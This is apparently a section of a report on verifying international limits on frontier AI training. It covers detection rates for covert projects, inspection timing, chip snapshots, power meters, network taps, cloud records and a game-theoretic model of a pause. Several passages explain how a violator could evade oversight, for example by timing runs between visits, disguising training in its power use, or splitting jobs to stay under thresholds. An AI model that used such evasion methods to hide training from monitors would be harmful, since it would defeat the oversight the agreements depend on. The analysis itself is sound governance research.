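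AI chips come from fewer suppliers than the metals, motors and electronics in a centrifuge. This should help monitors, because suspicious purchases were the first clue in three of the six cases. Chip smuggling gives a very rough idea of how quickly they might notice such purchases. Epoch AI guesses that reporters and the authorities have found a quarter of the smuggled chips, with an interval of 10% to 80%. If smugglers diverted chips steadily throughout 2024 and 2025, that would correspond to a detection rate of about 2.5% a month, with a range of 1% to 21%. But finding a shipment is easier than finding the data centre that received it.

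Inspectors might discover a nuclear violation years later by swabbing for uranium dust, but a training run leaves no similar trace. Once a project has erased its files and moved its chips, inspectors who arrive late may have only witnesses and business records to go on, so they would have a much smaller chance of proving that the run took place.

Biopreparat, which employed around 30,000 people at its height, suggests that even a very large staff can keep a secret. If it averaged 15,000 people over 16 years, one senior defector amounts to one per 240,000 person-years. Fewer people would know about an AI project, and at that rate a project with 500 people would have one defector every 480 years on average. This is too pessimistic about detection in some respects, because Soviet citizens could rarely travel and many employees did not know what their work was for. Rewards and safe ways to report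 could also raise the rate a great deal. Still, the comparison is a strong reason to doubt that someone will talk merely because many people know.

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) argues that AI research is harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because its only inputs with a notable physical presence are data centres and chips, and it needs relatively few of them. AI systems may also take over much of the work, and they are easier to copy and harder to detect than human researchers.

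Scher expects criminal penalties and social stigma to cut work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls this estimate speculative. A secret project would then have fewer lawful projects to hide among, and its recruiters would have to approach people who had reasons to refuse or report them.

How long a secret project goes unnoticed depends partly on its scale. A project with 500,000 chips has to buy, house and power 500 times as many as one with 1,000, so monitors should find it sooner unless it is much better protected. A single monitoring rate for all AI projects would therefore be misleading. The US National Academies considered scale when they studied secret nuclear programmes, asking how large a stockpile or production effort could become without detection.

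### Methods and judgments for AI

Scher's paper catalogues 28 ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, eight of them aimed at covert projects. They appear in rough order of priority, based on an informal weighing of costs and benefits:

1. Protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers, perhaps with asylum for their families.
2. Intelligence work on organisations and people already thought likely to break the rules.
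3. Intelligence work to identify others.
4. Interviews with researchers and officials.
5. International search warrants and inspections.
6. Public statements by leaders that secret work is a serious offence even if a superior orders it.
7. Polygraphs and research into better lie detection.
8. Sting operations, in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project, for example.

Several of these methods are unproven. Scher notes that the treaty banning chemical weapons lets members demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, which cannot refuse, but no member has ever used this power. Scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool, though even an unreliable result might prompt a closer look. The statements by leaders would discourage violations more than reveal them. The catalogue does not estimate how quickly any of the methods would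 find a project.

The few published estimates of the chance of discovery are opinions, not measurements. Koopmanschap and Barten say it is hard to estimate from public information what intelligence agencies could achieve by combining every method. The agencies may have a better idea, but they would have good reasons not to publish it.

One commenter on the AI Futures Project's scenario puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70%. This estimate assumes that the great powers have dismantled the AI chip industry and take the danger very seriously. The commenter gives no time limit, and the implied monthly chance of discovery depends heavily on it. A 70% chance of discovery within three years implies 3.3% a month. Within five years it implies 2%, and within ten years 1%, which is close to the rate in the historical cases.

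One of Plan A's authors is more confident, and says in a reply to another reader that monitors would very likely detect a project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents, even without new technology. The reply gives no probability or date. In the scenario itself, the parties are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have reliable lie detectors and AI systems that can check secret facilities without revealing what they see.

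That confidence depends on inventions that do not yet exist. The author estimates a chance of about two thirds that such lie detectors would arrive in a world like Plan A's, where AI is held at the level of the best human experts. A follow-up post to *Plan A* recommends speeding up work on both technologies, provided that developers do so openly enough to stop any one party from controlling either one. A reliable lie detector would also help turn suspicion into proof, because inspectors could ask officials whether they knew of a secret project, but only if a state with such a project let its officials answer.

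## How often to inspect declared data centres, and what it costs those who comply

The owner of a declared data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in 29 days. If inspectors visit every three months on dates the owner knows, the run can start the day after one visit and end two months before the next. That leaves the owner time to copy the weights elsewhere, clear the chips' memory and go back to serving customers. Inspectors who then count the chips and check what the chips are running will find nothing wrong.

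More frequent inspections help only up to a point, because 100,000 chips could finish the same run in three days. Inspectors need either evidence that remains after the run ends or equipment that stays on site between visits.

### Evidence that outlasts the run

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to preserve that evidence. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The scheme works as follows:

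1. At random times, a chip's firmware, the built-in software that controls it, takes a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory. The chip can store just a hash of the snapshot, a short fingerprint that changes completely if any of the data changes, while the owner keeps the full copy.
2. The owner also keeps a transcript of every large training run, with its data, code and settings and a series of intermediate copies of the weights.
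3. Inspectors pick registered chips at random and read the stored snapshots.
4. For each snapshot, the owner has to produce the transcript of the run it came from. Inspectors repeat short stretches of that run to check that the transcript is genuine, and then compare the run with the rules.

A snapshot without a matching transcript is evidence of a violation. The scheme also depends on tracking chips from the factory, since inspectors would never sample a chip they did not know about.

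The sample can be small because a large run has to use many chips. Even if every chip works at full speed for the whole period between inspections, the run needs at least this share of them:

f = operations in the run ÷ (number of chips × peak speed × length of the period)

The chance that n random checks all miss the chips involved is (1 − f)^n. For a chance P of finding at least one of them, inspectors therefore need:

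n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f)

If an owner with 100,000 H100s makes a forbidden run of 10^25 FLOP during a year, the run uses 0.32% of the roughly 3.15 × 10^27 operations the chips could perform in that time. This share is f, and it equals 317 chips working all year. Inspectors need about 725 checks a year, or two a day, for a 90% chance of catching the run. Shavit gives a similar figure of 771 checks a year for a case of this size.

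If the owner spreads the run over 31,700 chips to finish it in under four days, nearly a third of the stock holds evidence and six checks are enough. The owner can reduce the risk of detection only by using fewer chips for longer, which slows the breakout. Smaller runs require a larger sample, and catching a run of 10^24 FLOP, the lowest level at which any proposal would ban training, would take more than 7,000 checks.

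Nobody has yet built the whole scheme. Shavit's paper defines the problem of verifying a transcript but does not solve it. An owner might forge a transcript that leads to the right weights by a different route. Repeating part of the run would expose a crude forgery, but two runs of the same program usually differ slightly because chips do not always add numbers in the same order. Inspectors therefore have to tolerate small differences, which a careful forger could exploit. Baker and colleagues still list this as an open research problem, along with code and data designed to fool such a check.

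The snapshots also rely on firmware that the owner cannot alter, but current chips are not secure enough to guarantee this. Later designs therefore collect the evidence outside the chip. The engineering firm Amodo is building a pilot system that records the traffic of a rack of Nvidia H200 chips and reruns some of the work to check it, according to the firm's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*.

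Since 2023, developers have also come to rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the results. Generating those attempts takes much of the computing, so a transcript has to account for them too.

### How the interval sets the delay

Stored evidence is of no use until someone collects it. Suppose inspectors visit every T months and each visit has a chance p of revealing a violation. A violation that starts at an arbitrary moment goes on for T/2 on average before the first visit. Inspectors need 1/p visits on average to notice it, which means 1/p − 1 more after the first, each T months apart. Adding the two parts gives:

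mean detection delay = T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Chance of detection per visit | Weekly visits | Monthly visits | Quarterly visits | Yearly visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 days | 0.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 50% | 10.5 days | 1.5 months | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 25% | 24.5 days | 3.5 months | 10.5 months | 42 months |

Better visits can partly replace more frequent ones. Quarterly visits that each have a 50% chance of detecting a secret project take only a month longer on average to find it than monthly visits with a 25% chance, and they require a third as many trips.

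Inspecting known sites finds violations far faster than searching for hidden ones, even if inspectors often miss them. Monthly visits that each have a 50% chance of finding a violation (p = 0.5) give a detection rate of about 50% a month. That is roughly sixty times the 0.8% a month for hidden sites, estimated from past secret weapons programmes. A violator who could choose would therefore probably use a hidden site.

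Even if the average detection delay is 4.5 months, inspectors could miss a run that lasts longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes 10,000 chips 290 days, which is enough time for about three quarterly visits. If each visit has a 50% chance of detecting the run, all three would miss it one time in eight. Nine monthly visits over the same period would all miss it about one time in 500.

These figures assume that each visit has an independent chance of detecting a violation. But a trick that fools inspectors once will probably fool them again, so they should vary what they examine and not just repeat the same check more often.

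The formula also assumes that every visit has a chance of detecting the run. A 29-day run that leaves no trace may fall entirely between two quarterly visits. If it starts at a random time, inspectors have a 16% chance of catching it (29/91 × 0.5). Stored snapshots would raise that to 50%, because inspectors could detect the run at the next visit even if it had ended.

### Why visits should be unpredictable

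That 16% falls to zero if the owner knows the schedule and starts just after a visit. Inspectors can prevent this by making the same number of visits at random times, so that the chance of a visit tomorrow doesn't depend on when the last one was. With an average of four random visits a year, there would be a 27% chance of at least one during the 29 days. At p = 0.5, the chance of catching the run would be 15%, whatever start date the owner chose. That chance would rise to 38% with an average of one visit a month, and to 87% with an average of one a week.

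Choosing one random date in each quarter would be a weaker version of the same idea, because an owner inspected in the first week would know that nobody would return for nearly three months.

Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty did much of the work applying game theory to nuclear inspections. In an inspection game, the inspector chooses when to look and the violator chooses when to start. Suppose inspectors always check a site at the end of the year, can make one extra check before then, and never miss a violation that is under way. If the owner knows the extra check will come in the middle of the year, a violation can go undetected for six months.

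Now suppose the inspector draws the date at random, with probability density f(t) at time t, measured in years. If the violator delays the start slightly, from s to s + ds, the violation is shorter by ds. But with probability f(s)ds, the check falls within that delay and misses the violation, which then lasts until the end of the year, another 1 − s. These two effects cancel out if f(s) = 1/(1 − s), so the violator gains nothing by choosing one start date over another.

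The probabilities must add up to one, so the possible dates run from the start of the year to 1 − 1/e of a year, or about 7.6 months. The mean delay is 1/e of a year, or 4.4 months. Choosing the date at random saves about seven weeks without more inspections.

This saving is possible only if the owner does not know whether the check has already taken place, and physical visits do not meet that condition. An owner who sees the inspectors arrive can wait for them to leave and then start. In that case, no choice of date, random or fixed, can bring the average below six months. Checks that the owner cannot see avoid this problem, and a snapshot taken by the chip at a random time could be one if the firmware kept the timing secret.

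Random visits are therefore most valuable against short violations. Their uneven spacing is a drawback against long ones, because with four random visits a year on average, any given six-month period would have about a 13% chance of passing without a visit. A sensible schedule might combine random visits with a maximum interval between visits.

Visits also have to come without warning. An owner can stop a run and clear the chips within minutes, so even a day's notice would defeat an inspection that looks only at current work. A state may have good reasons to insist on notice, such as needing time to arrange visas and escorts or to protect unrelated secrets. If it gets notice, inspectors have to rely more on stored records and on equipment that stays at the site.

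### Equipment that stays behind

A power meter is the simplest such device. When thousands of chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between computing, which takes a lot of power, and exchanging results, which takes less. The site's electricity use therefore rises and falls regularly. Chips that serve customers handle requests of different lengths at different times, so their power use has no steady rhythm.

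The rhythm in the power draw drifts as chips slow down or overheat, so a test for one fixed frequency soon stops detecting it. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* tracks the drift with a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research. A simple meter is enough, because the method needs only two readings a second. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of runs that the operator did not try to hide.

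The paper also tests eight ways to hide a run. Only one defeats the method, by varying the amount of work in each step to an extreme degree, but monitors would still catch at least 87% of such runs within a day. In small experiments, this disguise also increased the computation needed to train an equally good model by 93 to 267%. If that held for large runs, a 290-day run would take between one and a half and three years, so monitoring could lengthen breakout time even when it misses the run.

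These results come from a simulated data centre because the researchers had no measurements from a real one. The hidden run uses 90% of the simulated site's peak power for AI work. The rest goes to smaller jobs, including training runs, which the site has whether or not it breaks the rules. A hidden run on a tenth of a very large site might look like one of these smaller jobs, even though a tenth of a site with a million H100-equivalents is 100,000. Batteries could also smooth out the rhythm in the power draw, so inspectors would want the meter between the batteries and the chips.

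Network taps give a more detailed picture by copying the traffic between chips. Those links carry so much data that recording all of it may be impractical, and in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Naci Cankaya expects that monitors would have to sample it. He estimates the upfront cost of the taps at 0.2 to 1.5% of the cost of the data centre. Standard commercial hardware already contains the technology they need, but engineers still have to work out the security and integration.

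Monitors could also limit the traffic instead of recording it, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than serving customers does. If each rack could send only 10 megabytes a second, sending one full update for a model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would take 28 hours. Ordinary training sends updates every few seconds. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* tests such limits from end to end, including against operators who try to evade them, and identifies advances in distributed training as the main threat.

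Chips already report their temperature, power draw and activity. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier on such readings that recognised training with 98.2% accuracy overall, but its accuracy was only 43 to 87% on the hardest workloads when operators disguised them.

A chip could also count its own operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a design in which small security circuits spread across the chip hold a usage allowance that shrinks with every authorised computation. Ten thousand of these circuits would occupy less than 1% of an H100. The H100 already has counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults and they are easy to tamper with. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure counters, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have them.

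| Method | Readiness | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip readings | Usable now if the operator cooperates | Almost none | The operator controls the chips |
| Site power meter | Usable now for rough checks, and tested for training only in simulations | Low | Small runs on large sites, and other loads with a similar rhythm |
| Network taps | Parts exist, and a pilot is under construction | 0.2 to 1.5% of the data centre | Too much traffic to record in full |
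| Limits on traffic between chips | Tested on a limited scale | Slower links | Better distributed training |
| Secure counters in chips | Five and a half to eight years away | Under 1% of the chip's area | Useless for older chips |

Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around all the devices, inside or outside the chip, until research makes substantial progress. Whistleblowing and interviews need less preparation than the devices. An agreement signed soon would therefore have to rely mostly on visits, what staff report and simple meters, with taps added as they become available.

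If the equipment works, it greatly shortens the detection delay. For a daily test with an 87% chance of success, the formula for visits gives a mean delay of about 16 hours. The delay then depends mostly on how long people take to examine an alarm.

### Money, downtime and false alarms

The equipment itself should be affordable. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A estimates verification hardware would cost billions of dollars at first, though less than ten billion, and would add 0.1 to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. For a site with 10,000 H100s, which would cost $460 million by the earlier calculation, that adds between $460,000 and $4.6 million. For one of the largest sites, costing $44 billion, it adds between $44 million and $440 million. Plan A's range overlaps with Cankaya's estimate for taps alone, which suggests that its lower figures may be too low if the taps are to cover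 traffic between chips.

A shortage of inspectors could limit inspections more than a shortage of money. Checking a thousand sites every month means 12,000 visits a year, which would take 250 teams if each made one visit a week for 48 weeks. Every team member would need technical training and the trust of governments that distrust each other. Continuous monitoring would reduce the number of visits, but technicians would still have to install the devices and check them for tampering.

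How much computing an owner loses to inspections depends on the inspection method. If inspectors took 771 chips a year from a stock of 100,000 and kept each for a week, the owner would lose about 0.015% of its computing. If the whole site shut down for one day a month, the owner would lose more than 3%. Few operators would accept that willingly, since the lost computing could be worth more than everything they spend on monitoring equipment.

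Honest operators also have to deal with false alarms. Suppose inspectors check a thousand honest sites every month with a test that wrongly flags 1% of them. That would produce 120 false alarms a year. An operator with one site would face one about every eight years, and a company with a hundred sites would face one a month.

If one of the thousand sites is breaking the rules and the test has a 50% chance of detecting it, inspectors would get on average about ten false alarms and half a true one in the first month, so only about one alarm in twenty would be genuine. After a year or two of false alarms, inspectors might stop taking them seriously.

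If inspectors acted only when a second, independent test with the same error rates agreed with the first, false alarms would fall from 120 a year to about one. But the chance of detecting a real violation each month would also fall, from 50% to 25%, and the mean delay would rise from 1.5 to 3.5 months. A slower but more thorough second test might avoid much of this loss, though it would cost more per alarm.

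Continuous monitoring can produce more false alarms even when each test is more accurate. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* sets its day-long test to flag 0.1% of honest workloads. Testing a thousand sites every day would then produce 365 false alarms a year, three times as many as the monthly check. Some alarms would also recur, because a scientific simulation with a rhythm like training's might trigger the test every time it ran. Once inspectors had identified such a program, they could ask the operator to declare it in advance, but a violator could then try to disguise training as that program.

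### When openness is itself a threat

Governments may care more about secrecy than about any of these costs. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that monitoring must show that a state is complying without revealing so much that it endangers the state's security. In many rivalries no level of openness meets both conditions, so the states keep arming even though both would be better off with a deal. Coe and Vaynman find evidence of this in the naval and military competition between the wars, in the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War.

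Iraq had grounds for its fears. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations' weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. The inspectors had a legitimate task, but their access was also useful to a government that was bombing Iraq.

Some of the secrets an AI inspector could learn would matter much more than others. The location and size of large data centres would help an enemy choose targets, but satellites already reveal most of this for the biggest sites. Military work is more sensitive because its timing and scale could show what a state is preparing for. A company's training methods may be the most valuable secret.

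Methods are also the hardest secret to protect because they take up so little space. Suppose a monitoring device had a flaw that leaked a thousand bits a second. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights of one byte each would take about 250 years to steal, but ten pages of text describing how to train it would take four minutes. A strict limit on outgoing data would therefore protect the weights but do little to protect the methods.

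The usual reply to Coe and Vaynman is to design checks that reveal the answer to one question and nothing else. For example, a network tap can send the inspectors only hashes of the traffic, while the owner keeps the traffic. The inspectors later choose some hashes at random, and the owner has to produce the matching data and repeat the computation on computers inside the site. The inspectors learn only whether the result agrees. The owner cannot invent a more innocent record afterwards, because it would not match the hash.

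Random sampling keeps inspections manageable. If inspectors check one record in a thousand, they have a 95% chance of catching an operator who falsifies 3,000 records. A large training run would involve far more than 3,000 exchanges. Smaller samples also expose fewer secrets and require fewer computers to check.

It is hard to settle who should supply those computers, because neither the inspectors nor the owner has reason to accept the other's machines. Baker and colleagues suggest small clusters that both sides can inspect and guard, but nobody has built one for this purpose. A zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets an owner prove a statement about a computation without revealing the computation, might eventually avoid the problem. For large models, the method is still so slow that inspectors could use it only on small samples.

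These designs weaken Coe and Vaynman's argument but don't refute it. They could reduce what an inspector learns from a routine check, but an alarm would probably require a closer look, when the owner's secrets would be most exposed. Frequent false alarms are therefore a security problem, because a hostile inspector could use them as an excuse to see more.

Baker and colleagues would limit the harm by monitoring only large-scale computing and by requiring several parties to agree before anyone could use a monitoring device to shut chips down. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects that research done now could make verification cheaper and less intrusive, and so allow agreements that governments would reject today. He is more pessimistic about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which face severe political barriers.

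### What cloud companies can notice

A government has an easier way to monitor private companies within its own country. Many AI developers rent chips from cloud companies, which already record much about their customers' work to bill them and keep the machines running. According to *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026), these records include the number and type of chips, the length of the job, the traffic between machines, how much data enters and leaves, and the energy used. Some cloud companies also record how busy each chip is. Cloud companies do not record a customer's code or data.

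This is enough to estimate whether a job is training and how large it is, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024). Ansari reports that classifiers using such information have recognised training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though not against customers trying to hide it. According to Ansari, a June 2025 game-theoretic report from RAND suggests another sign of AI work, an unusually large share of multiplications and additions among a chip's instructions.

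Energy use is less revealing for smaller jobs. RAND's example is BLOOM, a large language model from 2022, which used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day during training. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about what 150 H100s draw, and would be hard to notice at a large cloud site.

A customer could try to stay under a reporting threshold by splitting one run into several smaller jobs. Seferis and Fist propose that cloud companies first check each job against limits on total operations, speed and traffic between machines. A job that exceeds all three limits would count as training, and a job that exceeds one or two would count as possible training. The companies would then add up all such jobs that follow one another or exchange data, even if they run under different accounts or at different companies. To do this across companies, they would have to share their records.

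The first limit has to be well below the legal threshold to catch training runs split into pieces. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest 10^24. They accept more false alarms, arguing that few companies can afford such runs and that an unnecessary inspection does less harm than a missed one. Adding fake activity would not help the customer, because it can only increase the measured totals.

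The method aims to make a secret run take three years or more, by which time other developers would have overtaken it, rather than to make it impossible. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that means investigating anyone whose combined jobs exceed about 10^18 operations a second, or roughly 2,600 H100s at 40% utilisation. Three years may be too short a delay if a model remains dangerous after others have overtaken it. The method would also fail if training could be split into parts that exchange almost no data.

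A government can use cloud records only if the companies keep them honestly and share them. The Center for a New American Security (June 2026) points out that American cloud companies have no binding duty to verify who their customers are or to pass that information on. Cloud records also leave out developers that own their data centres, and those developers would have to report on themselves. A state that runs a secret project could order its cloud companies not to report it, so this kind of monitoring supports an international agreement only where the government wants to enforce it.

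The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which restricts government searches, may also limit such duties. *Compute Monitoring*, in a Harvard law journal, considers how it applies to them. A court might treat a cloud company as an agent of the government if the company has no reason of its own to monitor customers' data. Figures on computing use may have less protection than encrypted content, so a rule that requires companies to report only totals would probably be easier to defend in court as well as less intrusive.

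Thresholds exempt nearly everyone else. GovAI's *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure as a Service* recommends identity checks only for customers above a set amount of computing, to leave small developers alone. Ansari describes a proposal for cloud companies to count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at fixed fractions of the threshold, without looking at the customer's data. A business that rents one server with eight H100s would take ten years to reach 10^24 FLOP at 40% utilisation. But if regulators cut the threshold to a third each year to keep up with better methods, after three years the same server would reach the new threshold in four and a half months.

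## How much warning is enough

A finding protects an agreement only if it leaves enough time to respond. Arms-control specialists call this timely warning, and the condition for it is:

detection delay + response delay < breakout time

Suppose a project with 10,000 hidden chips starts a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes 290 days, and countermeasures need 60 days to take effect. Monitors then have 230 days to find the project if the run is to be stopped before it finishes. If they have a 3% chance of finding it each month, their chance of finding it in time is about 20%. A three-day run of 10^24 FLOP would finish before countermeasures took effect, even if monitors noticed it immediately.

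In practice, the monitor doesn't know the breakout time, though the condition assumes it does. Breakout time depends on how many chips are hidden, which the monitor is trying to find out, and it falls as methods improve. A careful monitor would use the shortest plausible figure and keep revising it.

Detection delay also varies, since monitors would find some projects within months and miss others for years. Monitoring can therefore meet the condition only with some probability, and the parties have to decide how high that probability must be.

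Governments also have to act on a finding, and their response has to undo what the violator gained. Gan cites a precedent from 1989, when American officials were considering how to verify START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. They distinguished between collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered strategically, and having countermeasures ready in time. An AI agreement could fail at any of these points. A government might doubt the evidence, think that responding is more dangerous than waiting, or respond only after the violator has copied the finished weights elsewhere.

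Gan's model of a pause between two rival powers includes most of these assumptions, so it can show how much each one matters.

### Why a follower six months behind needs a year

In the model, one country, the leader, is ahead of the other, the follower. Both agree to pause for 36 months once the leader's AI can automate machine-learning engineering. At full speed, the leader would need another 18 months from that point to build an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If the follower secretly resumes its programme, its breakout time is the time it needs to match the leader's frozen AI, which Gan calls the catch-up time.

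The follower progresses through its own research and by borrowing the leader's knowledge, for example from published papers, leaked methods or the output of the leader's models. Gan assumes that borrowing closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so the benefit of borrowing shrinks toward zero as the follower catches up.

Let d be the share of the gap that borrowing closes each month, a the monthly progress from the follower's own research, and G the gap when the leader halts. The gap first shrinks by a + dG a month, then more and more slowly as there is less left to borrow. It reaches zero after:

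T = ln(1 + u) ÷ d, where u = dG ÷ a

Here u is the ratio of borrowed to own progress at the start. A follower that was keeping pace before the halt was covering a + dG a month, so it was G ÷ (a + dG) months behind. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives:

catch-up time ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

This ratio is always above one, and it grows as the follower depends more on borrowing. Gan's inputs come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. A lag of six months and a catch-up time of 12 months give a ratio of two. That ratio requires u to be about 3.9, which means that 80% of the follower's progress is borrowed and that borrowing closes about 13% of the gap each month.

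If the initial gap is 100 points, the follower at first closes nearly 17 points a month, 13 of them through borrowing. After six months it has closed 69 points. The last 31 take another six months because there is much less left to borrow. In Gan's full model, research also speeds up while the follower catches up, as the number of chips grows and AI helps with the work. The same lag and catch-up time then imply that borrowing closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

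The lag is better supported than the catch-up time. In testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Chan also put China's best models several months or more behind America's. The 12-month catch-up time is a judgment, because no leading country has ever halted. The result is sensitive to both inputs. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a four-month lag would imply that the follower borrows 94% of its progress, and an eight-month lag would imply 58%.

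### How a pause shortens the warning

Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling every six months during the pause, since both countries can still build data centres to serve customers. The pace of research rises with the square root of compute, so the follower's own research could run twice as fast after a year and four times as fast after two.

A follower that waits a year before cheating faces the same gap and can borrow just as quickly, but its own research is twice as fast. That halves u to about 2, and the simple formula gives a catch-up time of 8.2 months (8.6 in the full model). If the follower waits two years, the simple formula gives 5.1 months (5.7 in the full model).

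The leader has therefore lost more than half its warning time, though its visible lead has not changed. A fixed detection standard would eventually fail. If the parties agreed that monitors must find any violation within a year, detecting a secret advance ten months later would be soon enough at the start of the pause. After a year of pause, the same ten-month delay would mean detecting the advance more than a month after the follower had caught up.

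Gan's model might not fit a hidden project, because Gan assumes that the follower secretly resumes its entire programme and benefits from all the growth in its compute. The follower could do that only in declared data centres, where inspectors would probably notice much sooner. If monitors tracked every new chip, a hidden stock of chips would hardly grow, and the catch-up time would shrink much more slowly than in the model.

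A hidden project would also start with fewer chips. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China amount to about a third of the country's compute. A secret project with a third of the follower's chips would do its own research at 58% of the follower's speed, and by the simple formula it would need 15.5 months to catch up instead of 12. With a tenth of the chips, it would need 19.5 months. These times assume that a small project can absorb borrowed knowledge as fast as a whole country, which seems generous to the violator.

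Better methods would shorten the warning. RAND's report on algorithmic secrets gives a rate at which they cut the compute needed threefold each year. If that continued and the follower obtained every new method, a year of pause would multiply the follower's effective compute by 12 instead of four. The simple formula then gives a catch-up time of 5.7 months after one year, about what Gan's model gives after two years. An agreement that restricted research would slow the improvement in methods, though leaks of unpublished ones could undo some of the benefit.

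### What it takes to deter a secret advance

Gan next asks when a country would rather comply than cheat. In the main example, each country values survival at 1 and full control of the future at 4. Each expects to get half of that control unless one side breaks out. Developing AI lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. The chance of a catastrophe, which would destroy everything of value, depends on how many countries advance.

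| What a country does | What its rival does | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 10% | 2.5 |
| Advances | Pauses and does not respond in time | 20% | 3.2 |
| Advances | Advances | 40% | 1.0 |
| Pauses | Advances | 20% | 0.6 |

If both countries pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Both therefore advance and get 1.0 each, although both would prefer that they both pause.

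Monitoring changes this by making a secret advance a gamble. Let h be the monitoring rate and w the response window, the catch-up time minus the response delay. Monitors find the advance in time with probability 1 − e^(−hw). The rival then restarts its own programme, and both countries are back in the race. Cheating does not pay if:

3.2 × e^(−hw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−hw)) ≤ 2.5

Rearranging gives e^(−hw) ≤ 1.5 ÷ 2.2. Taking logarithms gives the deterrence condition:

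h ≥ 0.383 ÷ w

Gan calls the 0.383 the breakout temptation. It is the logarithm of a ratio, which is the gain from a successful breakout over a race divided by the gain from cooperation over a race. With a window of 12 months, monitors need a detection rate of 3.2% a month. At that rate they would take 31 months on average to find a secret advance, but they would find about a third of such advances within the window, which is enough to make cheating not worth the risk with these payoffs.

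The condition also gives the shortest window in which a known detection rate would deter cheating. The record of secret weapons programmes suggested a rate of about 0.8% a month for hidden sites, which would require a window of four years. Monthly inspections of declared sites might achieve roughly 50% a month, which would require only 23 days. If the rates for AI are similar, monitors could deter cheating quite easily at declared sites but would struggle to do so at hidden ones.

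### What the parties will pay

Neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In Gan's example, each gains 1.5 from mutual restraint (2.5 instead of 1.0), and monitoring costs each of them 27 times the monthly rate, so the highest rate either will pay for is 1.5 ÷ 27, or 5.6% a month. Deterrence requires no more than that rate as long as the window is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.0556 = 6.9 months.

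| Months into the pause | Window, with no response delay | Monitoring rate needed | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% a month | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 months | 3.7% a month | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% a month | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% a month | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% a month | 0.70 |

The window falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of pause. Monitors could still deter a secret advance after that, but each country's payoff would be below the 1.0 it expects from a race, so both would refuse to pay for monitoring. This result depends strongly on the cost of monitoring and the response time.

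| Cost of monitoring | Immediate response | One-month delay | Two-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the baseline | Month 31.8 | Month 30.6 | Month 25.4 |
| Baseline | Month 18.9 | Month 14.8 | Month 10.9 |
| Double the baseline | Never | Never | Never |

At the baseline cost, each month of response delay shortens the agreement by about four months. The game covers the period up to month 31.8. By then only 4.2 months of the pause remain, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last only until month 10.9.

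These dates show how long cooperation could last, but countries might not cooperate at all. Racing remains a stable outcome throughout, because a country that expects its rival to race does best by racing too. Baker makes the same point about weak monitoring in general, arguing that it gives states a reason to cheat first in case others do.

Gan's baseline cost is illustrative and looks high in money terms. Deterrence takes 57% of each country's gain from cooperation at the start and 97% at month 18. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's initial monitoring hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars, which is very little next to the stakes in the model. But the game leaves out the secrets a country risks by admitting inspectors. Gan also assumes that governments can always buy a higher monitoring rate at the same price. More equipment in declared data centres would not help monitors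 find a hidden one, and governments may be unable to recruit informants inside a secret programme, whatever they pay.

### Rivals with similar compute

The baseline follower is very weak on its own. At equal capability, its own research moves at only 13% of the leader's full speed. Speed rises with the square root of compute, so 1.7% of the leader's compute would be enough to match that pace. Gan also tests stronger followers that are still six months behind but borrow less.

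| Follower's own research speed, relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time at the start | Agreement lasts until |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 1.7% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
| 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months | Never starts |
| 1.00 | 100% | 4.4 months | Never starts |

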